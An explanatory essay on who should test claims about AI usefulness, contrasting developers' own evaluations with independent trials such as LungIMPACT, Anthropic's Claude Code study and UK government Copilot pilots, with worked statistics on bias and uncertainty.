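# Independent government evaluation of claims about what AI is useful for

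## What a claim of usefulness is and how it can be tested

Most public evidence about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems are useful for comes from the companies that sell them. These companies run the tests or survey the customers, then decide which figures to release. Governments, universities and standards bodies have begun running their own tests, including government pilots of Microsoft's office assistant Copilot and randomized trials in hospitals. This raises the questions of whether the job of judging usefulness is moving away from developers and whether it matters who does it. It might not matter much, because a developer with careful staff and full access to its own product could measure usefulness better than an outsider with neither data nor money.

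A *utility claim* is a statement that using an AI system improves a real outcome, such as time, quality, cost or health. *Self-evaluation* is testing that the company making or selling a product carries out or controls. *Independent evaluation* is testing by a body that does not gain from the result and that controls the design, the data and the publication.

The claim "this assistant saves each worker half an hour a day" resembles figures that companies publish. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), for example, reports a saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day, based on the company's own survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses. For the half-hour claim to be true, workers must use the assistant on tasks that fill a good part of the day, and those tasks must take less time with it, including the time spent writing instructions and correcting mistakes. The work must not get worse.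 Every worker must also save the half-hour, but the figure behind such a claim is nearly always an average, which would be the same if one worker in six saved three hours and the other five saved nothing. An employer paying for the assistant would also want workers to put the saved time to good use.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's HAI institute, reduces the checking to what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. OpenAI's wording does reasonably well by this standard, because the company writes that workers *report* saving the time, and a survey is a fair way to learn what workers report. The claim and the test no longer match when someone repeats the number as time actually saved.

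### Benchmarks, uplift and outcomes

People who call an AI system useful may mean any of three things. They may mean that it scores well on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks usually run without a human user. They may mean *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with the system and what they would have achieved without it or with an older one. Or they may mean an *outcome* for an organisation or the public, such as lower costs or earlier treatment. The Center for Global Development's *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector* has four levels instead, because it separates whether people use a product as intended from whether using it changes what they know and do.

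An AI tool can score well on accuracy tests without improving outcomes for patients. qXR is a program that reads chest X-rays and flags abnormal ones. Earlier tests had found that it caught most abnormal X-rays and raised few false alarms, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. A trial called LungIMPACT then examined whether moving the flagged X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue would lead to faster diagnosis of lung cancer. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with the fast track and 46 days without it, and *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference could be due to chance.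 Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists, and Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said the bottleneck was in the steps after the X-ray report rather than in the reporting itself.

AI tools do sometimes improve outcomes. In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, economists ran a randomized evaluation of Letrus, a platform that gives students AI feedback on their essays. According to the Center for Global Development, students who used it wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests, and the state then expanded it to schools in all its regions. It seems to have worked partly because teachers' time for marking was the limiting factor, and the software freed up that time.

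The loss can also come earlier, between the benchmark and the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better. The researchers traced the gap to what happened in the conversations and afterwards. Users often left out symptoms, so a relevant condition came up in only about 66 to 73% of conversations, and many users then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models. The models tested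 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's, which may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages are probably out of date. The reason for testing with people still holds, because nobody could have worked out the size of the gap from the exam scores.

### Finding out what would have happened anyway

The half-hour claim is a comparison. A worker who spent two hours on email with the assistant saved half an hour only if the same email would have taken two and a half hours without it. Nobody observes what would have happened without the AI system, which is called the *counterfactual*, so testers estimate it from a comparison group of people, days or offices that resemble the ones with the system but don't use it.

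It is difficult to make the comparison group resemble the group that uses the AI system. Workers who volunteer for a new tool may already be quicker or keener than their colleagues, and a simple comparison would credit the tool with that difference. In a *randomized controlled trial*, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI system, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The LungIMPACT researchers randomly chose the weekdays on which flagged X-rays moved ahead in the queue. What the comparison group gets also matters. According to the trial's entry in the public register ISRCTN, the software was to read every patient's X-ray, and only the timing of its information would differ. The result therefore shows the effect of reordering the queue. It doesn't show whether the software is worth having as a second check on radiologists, though in 53 cancer cases it had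 flagged an X-ray that the radiologist's report described as normal.

Randomized groups still differ by chance, and testers express the resulting uncertainty with a *confidence interval*. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose that time spent on paperwork varies between workers with a standard deviation of 90 minutes a day, and that a trial with 100 workers in each group finds a saving of 30 minutes. The standard error of that difference is 90 × √(2/100), or about 13 minutes, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 5 minutes to 55. The result is therefore consistent with the advertised half-hour, but also with a saving of five minutes. With 1,600 workers in each group, the interval would run from 24 minutes to 36.

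In the LungIMPACT trial, Woznitza and colleagues estimated the ratio of time to diagnosis with the fast track to time without it at 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.16. Only 558 people in the trial had lung cancer, so the data fit anything from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one. For time to a CT scan, based on 13,347 scans, the ratio was 0.97 and the interval was much narrower, from 0.93 to 1.02. The trial is therefore good evidence that the fast track did little to shorten the wait for a scan, but weaker evidence that the same is true of diagnosis.

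Many utility claims rest on a *self-reported saving*, which is a user's own estimate of time saved rather than a recorded time. The user has to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool, and someone who likes the tool may guess too high. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official labour records. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, but their earnings and recorded hours stayed the same. The abstract of *Large language models, small labor market effects*, which uses the same Danish data, reports that any effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2% after two years, even among workers who reported large gains. The workers may still be right about their productivity, because people who finish a task early seldom go home early, and pay can lag output by years. But these records give no evidence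 that a reported saving of half an hour a day cuts the wage bill by the same amount.

Measuring how much time a model saves does not show what the saved time achieves. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* works through an invented trial in which civil servants draft briefing notes for ministers. Those with a language model take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, those without it take 4 hours 55 minutes, and expert graders give the two groups nearly the same marks for accuracy and quality (80% and 81%). People in both groups write about five notes each. The model therefore saves each person who uses it more than eight hours, but the example does not include what they did with that time.

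### Whether a test measures the right thing

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, traces the idea to psychology, where researchers wanted to test things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Productivity cannot be verified directly either. Emails sent per hour are easy to count, but an AI assistant that doubled them might make an office less productive.

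Government evaluators regard the problem as unsolved. In the United States it falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI testing centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written at CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman listed how to define and measure "AI-driven productivity" in different lines of work as one of the field's open questions. They also criticized many evaluations for lacking any human baseline and some for omitting error bars. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and on November 24 it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment (SI stands for super intelligence).

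Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to government work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviews more than 1,300 benchmark papers, sorted with the help of a language model. It found no benchmark that met all its criteria, which included following a whole process, using realistic public-sector tasks and reporting the measures that public bodies care about.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. The usual defence is *blind* (or *sequestered*) data, which the tester keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. Contamination is mostly a problem for benchmarks. It hardly affects a trial on next month's patients, because the X-rays for the trial have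 not been taken yet.

### Who could find out

Each possible tester of the half-hour claim sees a different part of the matter and has its own stake in the answer.

| Tester | What it can see | What it gains from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usage logs, unreleased models and all its own past tests, but little of how customers worked before | Sales and investment, if the answer is good |
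| Paid contractor | Whatever the client hands over | A fee, and perhaps the next commission |
| Customer | Its own staff, costs and work records | A sound purchase, though the managers who chose the product would like it to succeed |
| Academic group | Whatever partners and public access allow | Publications, which come more easily with a striking result |
| Standards institute | Models that developers submit and its own secret test data, but seldom a workplace | A reputation for accuracy |
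| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, usually in one sector | Protection of the public, and less blame for delay than for a bad approval |

Everyone in the table has an interest in the answer, though only the developer earns money directly from a favourable one. The customer is in some ways the best placed to test the claim, because an employer decides who gets a licence. It can hand out the first batch by lottery and compare the staff who got licences with those who didn't. The UK government points out in its guidance that because AI tools are delivered digitally, an organisation can randomize who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use them.

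*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, placed the burden of proof on AI companies, which "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed". The agency suggested independent certification as one way to do this, but thought it impractical to require it for every AI system. It also reported a concern that compulsory certification before release would favour large firms that can afford it.

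### Independence of funding, design, access and publication

It helps to consider the parts of independence separately, such as who funds a test and who supplies the data. A company can pay for a test and leave everything else to outsiders, and a publicly funded tester can depend on the company for all its data.

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, provided funding for LungIMPACT through its research centre at UCLH.

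*Design* covers the choice of task, comparison group and measure of success, and it probably offers the most room to get a favourable result without saying anything false. The LungIMPACT researchers chose time to a CT scan and time to diagnosis as their main outcomes. If they had chosen reporting time instead, they could have announced a cut of more than a quarter.

*Access* means that the tester can reach the product, its users and the data without the seller's permission. Some English hospital trusts already used qXR routinely before the trial began, so the health service there had access to at least the patients and the records. A chatbot's contract may prevent such access, and laws on outside testing differ.

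*Publication* concerns who decides whether and when a result comes out. Partway through LungIMPACT, Woznitza presented interim figures showing that the time to a CT scan was 27 days with the fast track and 32 without it, a statistically significant improvement, as the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*. In the final data, the median was 53 days in both groups. A seller with control over publication could have stopped at the interim figures and truthfully advertised them. The common safeguard is pre-registration, in which testers publish their methods and the outcomes they will measure before they have the data. In the revised Magenta Book, its manual for evaluating policy, the UK government (2026) now expects pre-registration in proportion to the size of the project. Pre-registration only helps if someone later compares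 the published result with the registered plan.

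## Developers' tests of their own products

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal, set the year before, of having an "automated research intern" by that month, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* makes the same complaint about AI companies in general. It compares them to the American meatpackers who vouched for their own meat until 1906, and to Boeing, whose employees did part of the regulator's checking of the 737 MAX. Its examples mostly concern safety and bias. Forum AI stands to gain from the outside certification it recommends, because it evaluates AI models itself.

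If the complaint is right, developers' tests favour a product more than other people's tests of the same product do. A few favourable studies by developers can't confirm this, because the products may be good. The evidence on this question goes back decades in medicine but consists mostly of single cases in AI.

### How a result can lean without fraud

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), reviewers of drug research have found that a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design and run the study, analyse the data, select results to report and word the conclusion. A company that wants a good result therefore rarely needs to invent data. AI developers have the same choices when they test their own products.

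The choice of task probably matters most. GitHub's own researchers timed 95 developers as they built a small web server in JavaScript. Those using GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant separate from Microsoft's office assistant of the same name, finished 55% faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, this result from a two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the material it covered. The measurement may well be right, since the consultancy McKinsey found similar savings in a lab study with more than 40 of its own developers. But an assistant is probably better suited to writing a small program from scratch than to changing a large program that other people wrote, which is the main work of many programmers.

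A developer can also make its product look more useful by comparing it with a weak alternative. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a systematic review, gives unsuitable comparison treatments as one reason why company-funded research favours the company's drug. An AI developer can choose to compare its product with no AI at all, a search engine, or the model that the customer already pays for. A new model's advantage over last year's model is likely to be smaller than its advantage over no AI at all.

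A developer that surveys only its keenest users can overstate its product's benefits, even when every one of them answers honestly. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, regular users of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) reported posting about 75% more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline and career stage. Anthropic, which makes one of these agents, Claude Code, warned that early adopters might have been more productive anyway. The warning was justified, because most of the advantage was absent when the same team later gave Claude Code to researchers chosen at random.

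The choice of outcome is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an assistant has no effect at all and its developer measures ten independent outcomes, such as speed, error rate and job satisfaction. For each outcome the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval. By chance alone the interval will exclude zero 5% of the time, and in half of those cases (2.5%) the assistant will look helpful. Each outcome therefore has a 97.5% chance of not looking significantly favourable, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is

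1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%.

If a product has no effect and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of appearing to show a benefit, a developer that measures twenty independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Real outcomes usually overlap, because people who work faster may also be more satisfied, and this overlap lowers the chance. But a developer can also split every outcome by age, job or country, and each split adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 2.5% by the number of outcomes, which for ten outcomes means accepting only results that would occur by chance at most 0.25% of the time. A reader can apply this correction only if the developer reports how many outcomes it measured.

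Checking the data early and stopping when they look good works in much the same way. If the assistant has no effect and the developer checks the results at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% to about 14%, and about half of those results favour the product. Data from a live product arrive all the time, so a software company can check as often as it likes. Interim figures from the LungIMPACT X-ray trial showed a convincing five-day gain, which had disappeared by the end.

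Finally, the developer may decide what to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. A statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a small group of companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another would win about 64% of votes between the two.

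Part of a gain like that can be real. If the ten versions differ in quality, the top scorer is probably better than average, and picking it is ordinary product development. The rest of the gain comes from luck. If ten identical versions each got a rating with a random error whose standard deviation was 15 points, the highest rating would be about 23 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted several variants to the real Arena and concluded that doing so can give an advantage even when the models are identical or nearly so.

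In this case members of the public, not the developers, scored the models, and they voted without knowing which model was which. The bias came from a rule that let companies keep some scores private. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points to another finding in the same study, that the Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the makers of closed models more data on what voters like. The paper concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, which is different from whether it helps them.

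### Evidence from drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is the largest check of whether sponsorship goes with favourable results. Andreas Lundh and colleagues carried it out for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports its findings as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two kinds of study.

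| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

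A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, 63 or 64 in 100 company-sponsored studies did. The evidence on results was rated moderate in quality, and the evidence on conclusions was rated low. The evidence on harms is too limited to support any conclusion.

Company studies were about as good as other studies at allocating patients at random, hiding the allocation in advance, following patients up and reporting all outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these standard checks for bias cannot explain the industry bias. A developer's AI study could therefore pass every item on a quality checklist and still favour the product, perhaps through the choice of comparison or the wording of the summary.

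Part of the gap could arise without bias if companies pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials in which different sponsors had tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. The observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but unpublished trials seem to explain most of it. According to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, Oostrom also found that the effect has declined since 2005, when pre-registration began to be required.

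Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These are the most cited trials, though, and doctors probably cite successes more than failures.

The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 describes how often results are favourable, and the data on how large the effects were could not be combined, so it would be a mistake to divide every AI company's claim by 1.27. The gap could easily be bigger for AI, because drug companies have to register many of their trials and submit evidence to a regulator, while a software company usually does neither before it advertises a time saving.

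### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on ordinary paid work. The test, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Graders compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), in September 2025 they rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert 47.6% of the time on a set of 220 tasks, with OpenAI's own GPT-5 a close second. Both companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so these scores are out of date.

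OpenAI's GDPval test ranked a competitor's model first, which is some evidence that the company did not tune the test to favour its own. But OpenAI also gains from the broader claim that AI models can nearly match professionals, whichever model is ahead. GDPval is also a benchmark, so it does not measure uplift. No user has to explain a half-formed task to the model or decide whether to trust the answer. OpenAI found that models finished the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people, but this figure excludes the time a real user would spend checking the output. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed the case with human oversight separately.

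OpenAI's figures on its own research staff come closer to real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks its researchers give them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

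The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so the rise may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the agents never improved, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would still raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 47%. OpenAI's real mix is more varied, and its agents surely did improve, but readers can't tell from the two headline percentages how much of the rise came from each cause.

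A success rate also depends on how success is judged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that an AI classifier judged the sessions and that OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks where 35 succeed, 41 fail and 24 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. The November estimate may have used a different rule, but a reader would need the real number of uncertain cases to know how reliable its 46% figure is. The September post also says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting such tasks as successes would be reasonable for some purposes, but it would not show that the agent could do the job alone.

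Figures like these also tend to be overstated when repeated. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, a measure of the software's running time. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), an article in Fortune, reported this as more than three days of research output.

The reports still have some value. OpenAI published the 25% along with the 79%, and it acknowledged in its September post that its researchers had more computing power than before, which could also explain why they ran more experiments. The figures show that agents do a growing amount of work at OpenAI, but without a counterfactual they don't show how much the agents speed up the research.

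### Waymo's crash record

Outsiders can check part of what developers claim about driverless cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Since 2021, US road-safety regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the regulators publish the data. Waymo therefore can't quietly leave out an injury crash, and anyone can count the reports. But the data don't include the total distance the cars drove, which an outsider needs to calculate a crash rate. The crash rate for human drivers is an estimate, because people don't report every crash. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the human rate, which makes Waymo's look better by comparison.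 Analysts also have to decide which human drivers to compare with Waymo's cars, because the cars drive in particular cities.

Still, the estimated human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's 82% advantage, and a sceptic can redo the calculation with a different human rate. No law requires makers of office software to publish comparable records, so nobody can check a claim about hours saved in this way.

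### Anthropic's trial with social scientists

Developers sometimes publish results that are not good news for their products, as Anthropic did on December 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) summarises a working paper by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, who recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada (Faisal, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, 2026). They followed the 248 scientists who already used coding agents as a separate group. They randomly chose 400 of the remaining 960 to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, and the other 560 served as the control group.

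After six months, the researchers with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They had submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the two groups' papers almost the same grades for quality. A large rise in papers within six months is therefore unlikely, but a rise of 10% would still fit the data. Six months is short for academic work, and some of the extra projects may yet become papers.

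The time saved seems to have gone into more of the same kind of work. In the Korean-language *Researchers given Claude Code started 14% more projects*, Song (2026) reports that 55% of the researchers with access found coding faster or easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write. Among researchers who did not use coding agents, 56% called getting data a moderate or major constraint, compared with 49% for writing and 34% for data cleaning and coding. A developer that had asked only about coding speed would have reported a much more favorable result.

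The 14% figure could be too high or too low. Participants reported their own project starts and knew whether they had received Claude Code, so some may have overcounted. But by the end, 27% of the control group regularly used coding agents, compared with 46% of those offered free access. The trial measured the effect of offering the tool, and the effect of using it may well be larger.

Several things made this result hard to withhold. The authors had registered their outcomes and statistical models in advance. Song says that MIT's business school, Sloan, paid for the research and that Anthropic contributed only accounts and computing for the analysis. MIT's recruitment notice presented the research as a study at the university. In May, before the result was known, Anthropic publicly promised to publish it.

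Pre-registration seems to have made a practical difference here, since without it either of two favorable figures could have been the headline. Among researchers who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial, access to Claude Code was associated with a 23.6% increase in papers. The authors had not registered that analysis and treated it as exploratory. The 248 early adopters submitted or posted 27% more papers than the control group, which the authors presented as a difference between groups rather than an effect of the tool.

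However, the trial was not independent in the sense used here. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. The result was also fairly comfortable for Anthropic to publish. After the free months ended, 31% of the researchers who had received access paid for a subscription, compared with 14% of the control group, so the trial may have increased sales.

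In an earlier randomized trial, Anthropic found that software developers who learned a new code library with AI help understood it less well afterwards. Of the 52 engineers, those who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the coding task only marginally faster, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. By contrast, when Anthropic surveyed its own staff, they reported that Claude made them 50% more productive.

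These trials show that developers' tests don't always favor their own products. They can't be used to estimate how often developers leave disappointing studies unpublished, because outsiders see only the published ones. A register of every study a company starts would make that estimate possible, roughly as pre-registration did for drug trials.

### What only a developer can measure

A month before the trial's results came out, Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. No university could have done this, because only Anthropic has the logs. The logs can show which tasks people bring to a model and which they avoid, across far more users than any trial could recruit. But a log usually ends when the user closes the session, and it doesn't include the paper that came out of the work or what the scientist would have done without Claude.

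The company therefore had to rely on assumptions when it estimated what the tool could do for science. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports an estimated gain of about two times in computational fields with current technology, and up to 16 times in the most optimistic case. The trial found 14% more projects and 3.5% more papers in one group of disciplines over six months, so its results don't contradict these scenarios. They do suggest that time saved on one task can be a poor predictor of how much research gets finished.

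Developers are also the only ones who can test models before release or see how their own staff use them, unless they give outsiders access. They sometimes do, but readers of the resulting evaluations may not see all the evidence. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI.

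Most questions about usefulness can be answered with less access than that. Anthropic contributed 400 subscriptions, worth about $200 each, to the social-science trial, along with some computing for the analysis. A university or government running the same trial independently could have bought the subscriptions for about $80,000.

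## Government pilots of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on their own staff at a much larger scale than Anthropic's trial with social scientists. Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs that drafts and summarises text, writes up meetings and answers questions about documents the user has permission to open. Since 2024, public bodies in the UK and Australia have given it to tens of thousands of employees and asked them how much it helped. These bodies are customers who earn nothing from Copilot's sales, so they lack the most obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. The time savings they report still range from about 12 to 43 minutes per person per day.

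### The cross-government experiment

Twelve UK public bodies, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, shared 20,000 Copilot licences between 30 September and 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service, a central technology unit, organised the trial. According to its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a year of 220 working days, that comes to about 95 hours, or 13 working days of 7.4 hours, which matches the total the unit published.

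The estimate of 26 minutes a day comes from one survey question. Near the end of the trial, the unit asked licence holders how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The unit replaced each answer with the middle of its band, counted everyone in the top band as saving 60 minutes, and took the average. About 17% had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third estimated that they saved over half an hour.

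The arithmetic is reasonable, and capping the top band at 60 minutes probably makes the average slightly too low. The answers are the weak part, because respondents had to estimate their own average savings over several weeks of varied work. People can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, as METR found when it timed experienced programmers. Although the unit called the trial an experiment, it described no comparison group of staff without Copilot and no measurements from before the trial.

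Only 7,115 people, about 36% of licence holders, answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener users than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If respondents did save an average of 26 minutes and everyone else saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be 26 × 7,115 / 20,000, or about 9 minutes. So even if every answer was accurate, we can conclude only that the average was probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

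Other features of the trial may have made Copilot look less useful than it could be. Some departments handed out licences late, the last month overlapped with Christmas, and many people were still learning how to write instructions for it. The models behind Copilot in 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

The Government Digital Service disclosed most of these limits. It described the savings as self-reported and said it could not identify how people spent the time. But it wrote in its summary that participants "saved" 26 minutes a day, and did not write that users "reported" saving them until its conclusion. It also had some stake in a good result, because it ran the trial as part of a government initiative to increase the use of AI.

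### A closer look by one department

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences and studied their use in more detail. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to UK staff chosen at random, according to the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In November 2024, the department asked all licence holders to keep a diary for one week, recording how long each task they did with Copilot took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

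The department received 312 diaries, and 300 people agreed to let it analyse theirs. Only 54 of these 300 people (18%) had been chosen at random, and the rest were volunteers. Based on the rough split of licences between the two groups, about 35% of the volunteers took part, compared with only 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The department decided not to correct for this because the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. But with only 54 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

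Of the 300 participants, about 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% skipped the question.

The department treated the time savings more strictly than the cross-government survey had. It looked into extreme values and removed those that seemed to be mistakes, such as entries by people who had typed minutes into a box meant for hours. It also asked whether the person had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If they hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This changed some of the averages a great deal:

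| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department published no daily total, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the adjusted average saving for each kind of task by the number of those tasks in the diaries, then adding the results, gives about 610 hours for 300 people in one week, or roughly 24 minutes per person per working day. This is close to the cross-government figure. The unadjusted averages would give about 55 minutes, so the adjustment, based on two yes-or-no questions, removed more than half of the apparent saving.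 The cross-government survey reported no such adjustment.

The adjustment may subtract too much in some cases. If someone makes a picture for a presentation only because Copilot makes it easy, they spend extra time, but the picture may be worth something. Counting that time purely as a loss is cautious, and a reader who values the extra work would put the saving somewhere between the two totals.

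### Watching people work

To check the diaries, the department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. One researcher timed each person, and another marked the work out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
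| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users summarised two reports better and in less than a third of the time. They were slower and less accurate in Excel. They made slides faster, but the slides were much worse. In a survey about time saved, the slides would have counted as a success, although someone would have had to correct them afterwards.

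Each average here comes from two or three people, so one unusually good Excel user could have reversed a result. The department therefore advised caution, but it still concluded that the sessions and the diaries showed similar trends, and took this to suggest that bias had only slightly affected the reported savings. This conclusion seems too generous. For data analysis, diary keepers reported saving more than half an hour per task even after the adjustments, while the people observed took longer with Copilot. For presentations, the diaries showed no saving and the sessions showed one of nearly eight minutes. There are too few observations to show whether the diaries were roughly accurate.

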